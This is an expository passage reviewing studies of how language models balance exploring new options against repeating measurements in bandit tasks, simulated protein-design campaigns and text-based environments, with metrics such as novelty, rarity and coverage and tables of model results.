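Guiomar and colleagues looked for internal signals of evidence in gpt-oss-20b. They first fitted a behavioural model to its choices in the button task. This model describes, for example, whether an agent gives more weight to early or recent evidence and how closely its choices follow its beliefs. It also predicts how the agent's internal estimate should change from round to round, and the researchers found corresponding changes in activity inside gpt-oss-20b.

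Even if a language model represents a running belief, its choices may not depend on that belief. Recovering evidence from the model's activity is less surprising than it sounds, because the whole history is in the prompt, which the network has to process. As with recurrent networks, an auditor would need to compare the model with an untrained copy as a control.

A causal test would be stronger. Chen and colleagues cite work by Rahn and colleagues (2024) that tried to improve exploration by activation steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. More varied choices after steering would show that the pattern affects behaviour, but the variety could come from random exploration. If the pattern represents uncertainty and the model uses it to direct exploration, strengthening it for one option should make the model choose that option more often.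 This effect should remain when the auditor swaps the options' names and order.

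## Language models planning experiments

In a bandit, the agent chooses from a short list of options. A language model that plans experiments usually has to think of the options itself, often from among thousands of possibilities. It must also decide whether to measure a new candidate or remeasure a promising one, whose single high reading may have been luck. In *Explore or Confirm?*, an October preprint, Karim and Keon (2026) measured how five models make this decision.

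### A simulated laboratory

In the simulation, a candidate is a string of four letters from A to T, so there are 160,000 candidates. Each has a hidden true value of up to 8.76. A campaign has 15 rounds of four measurements. About 15% of measurements fail and return nothing. The rest return the candidate's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. At the end, the agent nominates one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value.

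Most random changes to a protein ruin it, so the simulator accepts measurement orders only for the best 7% of candidates, which Karim and Keon call viable. It rejects any other order and prompts the agent for a replacement. If it rejects three replacements, the agent loses the measurement. The agent starts with one viable candidate and its value, 6.87, but has to guess which others are viable.

The true values come from a computer-generated landscape called the grid and from published measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. The proteins' letters are scrambled so that the models can't answer from memory. This was necessary because Opus 4.7, when shown the real letters, named the best GB1 variant in the first round of 11 out of 20 campaigns.

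Karim and Keon compared the models with three scripted rules. On the grid, the guessing rule re-tests its best candidate once a round and uses the other three measurements on untried candidates that differ from it by one letter. The informed rule does the same but is given the set of viable candidates. The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter adds at each position and tests the new candidates with the highest predictions. It also re-tests one leading candidate in most rounds and its four best candidates in each of the last three rounds.

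### Too many repeats and too few

The final pick can fall short in two ways. The agent may never measure the best candidates, or it may measure a good one and then nominate a worse one:

$$v^*-v_{\text{pick}}=\underbrace{(v^*-v_{\text{best measured}})}_{\text{exploration loss}}+\underbrace{(v_{\text{best measured}}-v_{\text{pick}})}_{\text{selection loss}}.$$

$v^*$ is the highest true value in the landscape. Repeating a measurement reduces selection loss. Suppose two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.7. The worse candidate looks better 36% of the time with one reading each and 23% of the time with four, but the extra readings use a tenth of the budget.

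The five models ranged in age from Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) to GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026). They ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Their prompt contained all past orders and readings but didn't mention measurement error. The results on the grid were:

| | Measurements spent on repeats | Value of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
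| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | – | – |
| Informed rule | 23% | 8.00 | – | – |

The first three models repeated measurements far more than any scripted rule. They chose well among the candidates they measured, but they measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the guessing rule, but in 78% of campaigns its final pick had only one reading, compared with 2% for the guessing rule. The five agents would look similar to an auditor who checked only their final picks.

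The right number of repeat measurements depends on the landscape. On the grid, the ten best candidates are all within a third of a noise standard deviation of the top value, so measuring each once barely helps to rank them. The ten best are spread over about three noise standard deviations on GB1 and nearly seven on PhoQ, and the best scripted rule on each protein almost never repeats a measurement. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeats too little only on the grid. On GB1, its 11% repeat rate was higher than the best rule's, and nearly all its loss came from exploration.

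Even on the grid, the language model's low share of repeats may not be its main problem. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns, replacing the last round with re-tests of its three leading candidates. This improved the final pick by 0.09, about a quarter of the model's selection loss. They suggest that an agent has to confirm its results throughout the campaign. But they also used reinforcement learning to train a small network on other generated landscapes, and it scored 7.87 on the same campaigns. Only 10% of its measurements were repeats, and most of those were second attempts at failed measurements.

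### What a list of candidates changed

To find out why three models repeated so much, Karim and Keon gave them three kinds of help on the grid. The ledger summarized the readings for each candidate, in case the models were losing track. The landscape note explained how letters determine a candidate's value and that viable candidates tend to be neighbours. The Menu listed ten untried candidates, each one letter away from one of the agent's three best, and ranked them with a simple model fitted to the agent's own readings. The table shows the change in the share of repeats, in percentage points:

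| | Ledger | Landscape note | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

Karim and Keon conclude that these models repeat because they run out of new candidates worth trying. Results on GB1 support this. Without the Menu, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 different candidates per 60-measurement campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 measured 2.4. The Menu improved their final picks by more than three units. On the grid, the Menu led both models to better candidates, but they became worse at selecting among them by about as much.

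The Menu also ranks the names it supplies and puts untried candidates into the prompt, which may make the model more likely to choose them. Comparing the Menu with a list of random untried neighbours in random order would show how much the ranking matters.

A shortage of candidates also can't fully explain the repeats. With the Menu, about 68% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's measurements were still repeats, as were about 60% of DeepSeek V3.1's. In an earlier set of campaigns, both models, like Opus 4.7, often re-measured the starting candidate, whose value was already known. Without those measurements, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of repeats fell from 94% to 70%. The risk of rejection wasn't the main cause either, since at least three quarters of each of the three models' measurements were still repeats when rejected orders carried no penalty.

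### Novelty, rarity and coverage

The share of repeats doesn't show how different the new candidates are from the old ones. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in September for five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models planned ten rounds of experiments on seven published datasets, including some on chemical reactions and proteins. Each candidate combines one label from each of several components, such as one ligand and one solvent.

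Novelty is the share of components in which a candidate $x$ differs from the most similar candidate already tried:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac1N\min_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_i\neq h_i].$$

$N$ is the number of components, and $H$ is the history of tried candidates. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

Rarity measures how surprising the candidate's labels are, given how often the agent has picked each one before:

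$$\text{rarity}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{-\ln q_i(x_i)}{\ln(m+n_i)},\qquad q_i(\ell)=\frac{c_i(\ell)+1}{m+n_i}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of candidates tried, $n_i$ the number of labels that component $i$ can take, and $c_i(\ell)$ the number of times the agent has picked label $\ell$. A label the agent has never picked scores 1.

Coverage gain is the share of all labels that the agent touches for the first time:

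$$\text{coverage gain}=\frac{\text{number of labels newly touched}}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Akke and colleagues adjust each score by subtracting the average score of a random draw from the untried candidates, given the same history. An adjusted score of zero means the agent explored as much as it would have by choosing at random, and a negative score means it explored less.

Suppose an agent can combine three ligands (A, B, C) with three solvents (X, Y, Z) and has tried A–X and A–Y. It now picks B–X. This differs from A–X in one of two components, so its novelty is 0.5. Of the seven untried combinations, five have a novelty of 0.5, and two, B–Z and C–Z, have a novelty of 1. A random pick from these seven would have an average novelty of 0.64, so the excess is −0.14. Although the agent picked a new ligand, it explored less than a random pick would on average.

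Now suppose the agent had instead tried A–X, B–Y and C–Z before picking B–X:

| | Raw score after two trials | Excess over chance | Raw score after three trials | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.50 | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rarity | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Coverage gain | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The raw scores for rarity and coverage are lower after three trials because every label has already appeared. All six remaining combinations have the same scores, so the agent could not have explored more, and the drop is not evidence that it has become less exploratory. Without the random baseline, an auditor would report a decline in exploration in almost any long campaign.

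Chance is not the ideal amount of exploration, though. In the experiments, a UCB rule's novelty was 0.14 to 0.17 below chance, because the rule favours candidates with high predicted values as well as uncertain ones. It is more useful to compare the models with rules that the auditor understands. When the prompt included the full chemical names, the models' novelty was 0.26 to 0.34 below chance, while even a purely greedy rule was only 0.24 to 0.26 below.

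Low novelty didn't always mean poor results. With full chemical names, the models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but no configuration clearly beat the average statistical method across all seven.

### Searching without noise

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) uses three tasks with exact feedback, so repeating a query never gives new information. In one task, HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, TreeSearch, some branches start with high rewards that soon stop growing, while others start low and end much higher.

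In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four particular variables to be set correctly. The agent gets no hint of this condition until all four are correct, and if it never meets the condition, it scores at most 40/120, or 0.33.

Each task has a simple baseline that searches widely or at random, then favours promising areas. In MaxSatSearch, the baseline uses half its queries on random settings, then changes one variable at a time in the best setting found so far. A random setting meets the repeated condition with probability 1/16, so at least one of 24 random queries meets it 79% of the time.

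The researchers also split the budget of 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result. The table shows average scores, where 1 is the best possible, for one long run and for four short ones:

| | HillSearch: one run | Four runs | TreeSearch: one run | Four runs | MaxSatSearch: one run | Four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
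| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Simple baseline | 0.97 | – | 0.96 | – | 0.84 | – |

The GPT-5 models ran with minimal reasoning. In one long run, every model did worse than the baseline on every task. Qwen2.5-7B typically settled on the first good hill or branch and spent most of its remaining queries there.

Splitting the budget into four short runs shouldn't help an agent that explores well, because one long run could include all the same experiments. If splitting does help, the agent is using its full budget poorly. An auditor can run this test without knowing the agent's beliefs. A lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent explores well, because it may explore badly in both long and short runs.

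How far the models fall short depends on the traps that JafariRaviz and colleagues built into the tasks. On a curve with a single broad hill, searching near the best point so far would work well.

### Exploring without a task

In May 2026, *Look Before You Leap* tested how well agents explore without a goal. Each agent had up to 100 steps to learn as much as it could about a text-based environment. The researchers had listed checkpoints in advance, such as places, objects and possible actions, and scored each agent by the share it found.

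Reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success lowered the average coverage of Qwen3-4B from 28.5% to 18.8%:

| | Coverage before training | Coverage after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 35.5% | 32.8% | 19.2 | 35.5 |
| ScienceWorld (simple science) | 29.3% | 12.9% | 87.8 | 43.4 |
| TextCraft (crafting objects) | 20.6% | 10.8% | 21.9 | 14.5 |

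In ScienceWorld, both coverage and the number of steps fell by about half or more, so the trained model may have stopped sooner. It had been trained on tasks that end when the agent succeeds, but here it had no task. In ALFWorld, it took more steps and still found slightly less, which is better evidence that its search had become less efficient. An auditor could separate early stopping from less efficient search by comparing coverage after the same number of steps.

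The researchers also tested whether the discoveries were useful by giving a summary of them to an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same environment. Summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which covered 89.5% of checkpoints, raised the success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Summaries from the untrained Qwen3-4B lowered it by 2.2 points, while those from the trained Qwen3-4B, which covered fewer checkpoints, lowered it by only 0.8. Coverage weights every checkpoint equally, whether or not it helps with later tasks.

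### Motives and repeated measurements

An auditor can measure novelty, rarity and coverage using only a record of what the agent tried. A bandit regression also requires the agent's beliefs about every option and a list of the options it considered. Akke and colleagues also fitted such a regression, with one weight on expected value and one on uncertainty. They estimated both quantities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts untried candidates from similar tried ones. The weight on uncertainty was strongly negative for the language models. As with the recurrent networks, this weight could mislead if the models' beliefs differ from the assumed ones. It also shows an aversion to uncertainty only if the models considered the candidates they didn't choose. In 20% of its campaigns on one chemical task, GPT-5.4 never mentioned the best ligand. The regression treats a ligand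 that the model never considered the same way as one that it considered and rejected.

The measures based on the record alone avoid this problem because they don't measure motives. The novelty score would be the same whether an agent picked a distant candidate to reduce uncertainty, because its name sounded promising, or at random.

Akke and colleagues used another language model to rate how strongly each passage of the models' written reasoning expressed an intention to explore. Although 92% of the passages mentioned exploring, the ratings did not correlate with novelty or rarity. Adding an instruction to consider the whole search space barely changed either measure.

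They suspected that the models stay close to whatever candidates appear in the prompt. To test this, they removed the list of past results from the prompts of agents that could still consult a statistical tool, and novelty rose. This supports their explanation, which would also account for some of the Menu's effect. But without the list, the agents relied more on the tool's suggestions, so some of the added exploration may have come from the tool.

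Novelty also fails when a repeated measurement is the informative choice. Suppose an agent has only one reading for each of two candidates, 7.9 for the first and 7.6 for the second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Measuring the first candidate again has zero novelty, but it may show that the second is better. On average, the repeat improves the final pick by 0.06. If the readings were exact, the repeat would have the same novelty but would not improve the pick.

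An auditor can tell these cases apart by changing the noise. Karim and Keon did this in a separate test, where the models saw a fixed history and chose four more measurements, with every candidate viable. When the models were told that readings were exact, repeats made up 24% of the measurements chosen by Opus 4.7, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56% for DeepSeek V3.1. When the readings were noisy and the models were told so, the shares rose to 62%, 95% and 94%. The models therefore responded to noise, but even when told that readings were exact, they chose many repeats that could give them no new information.
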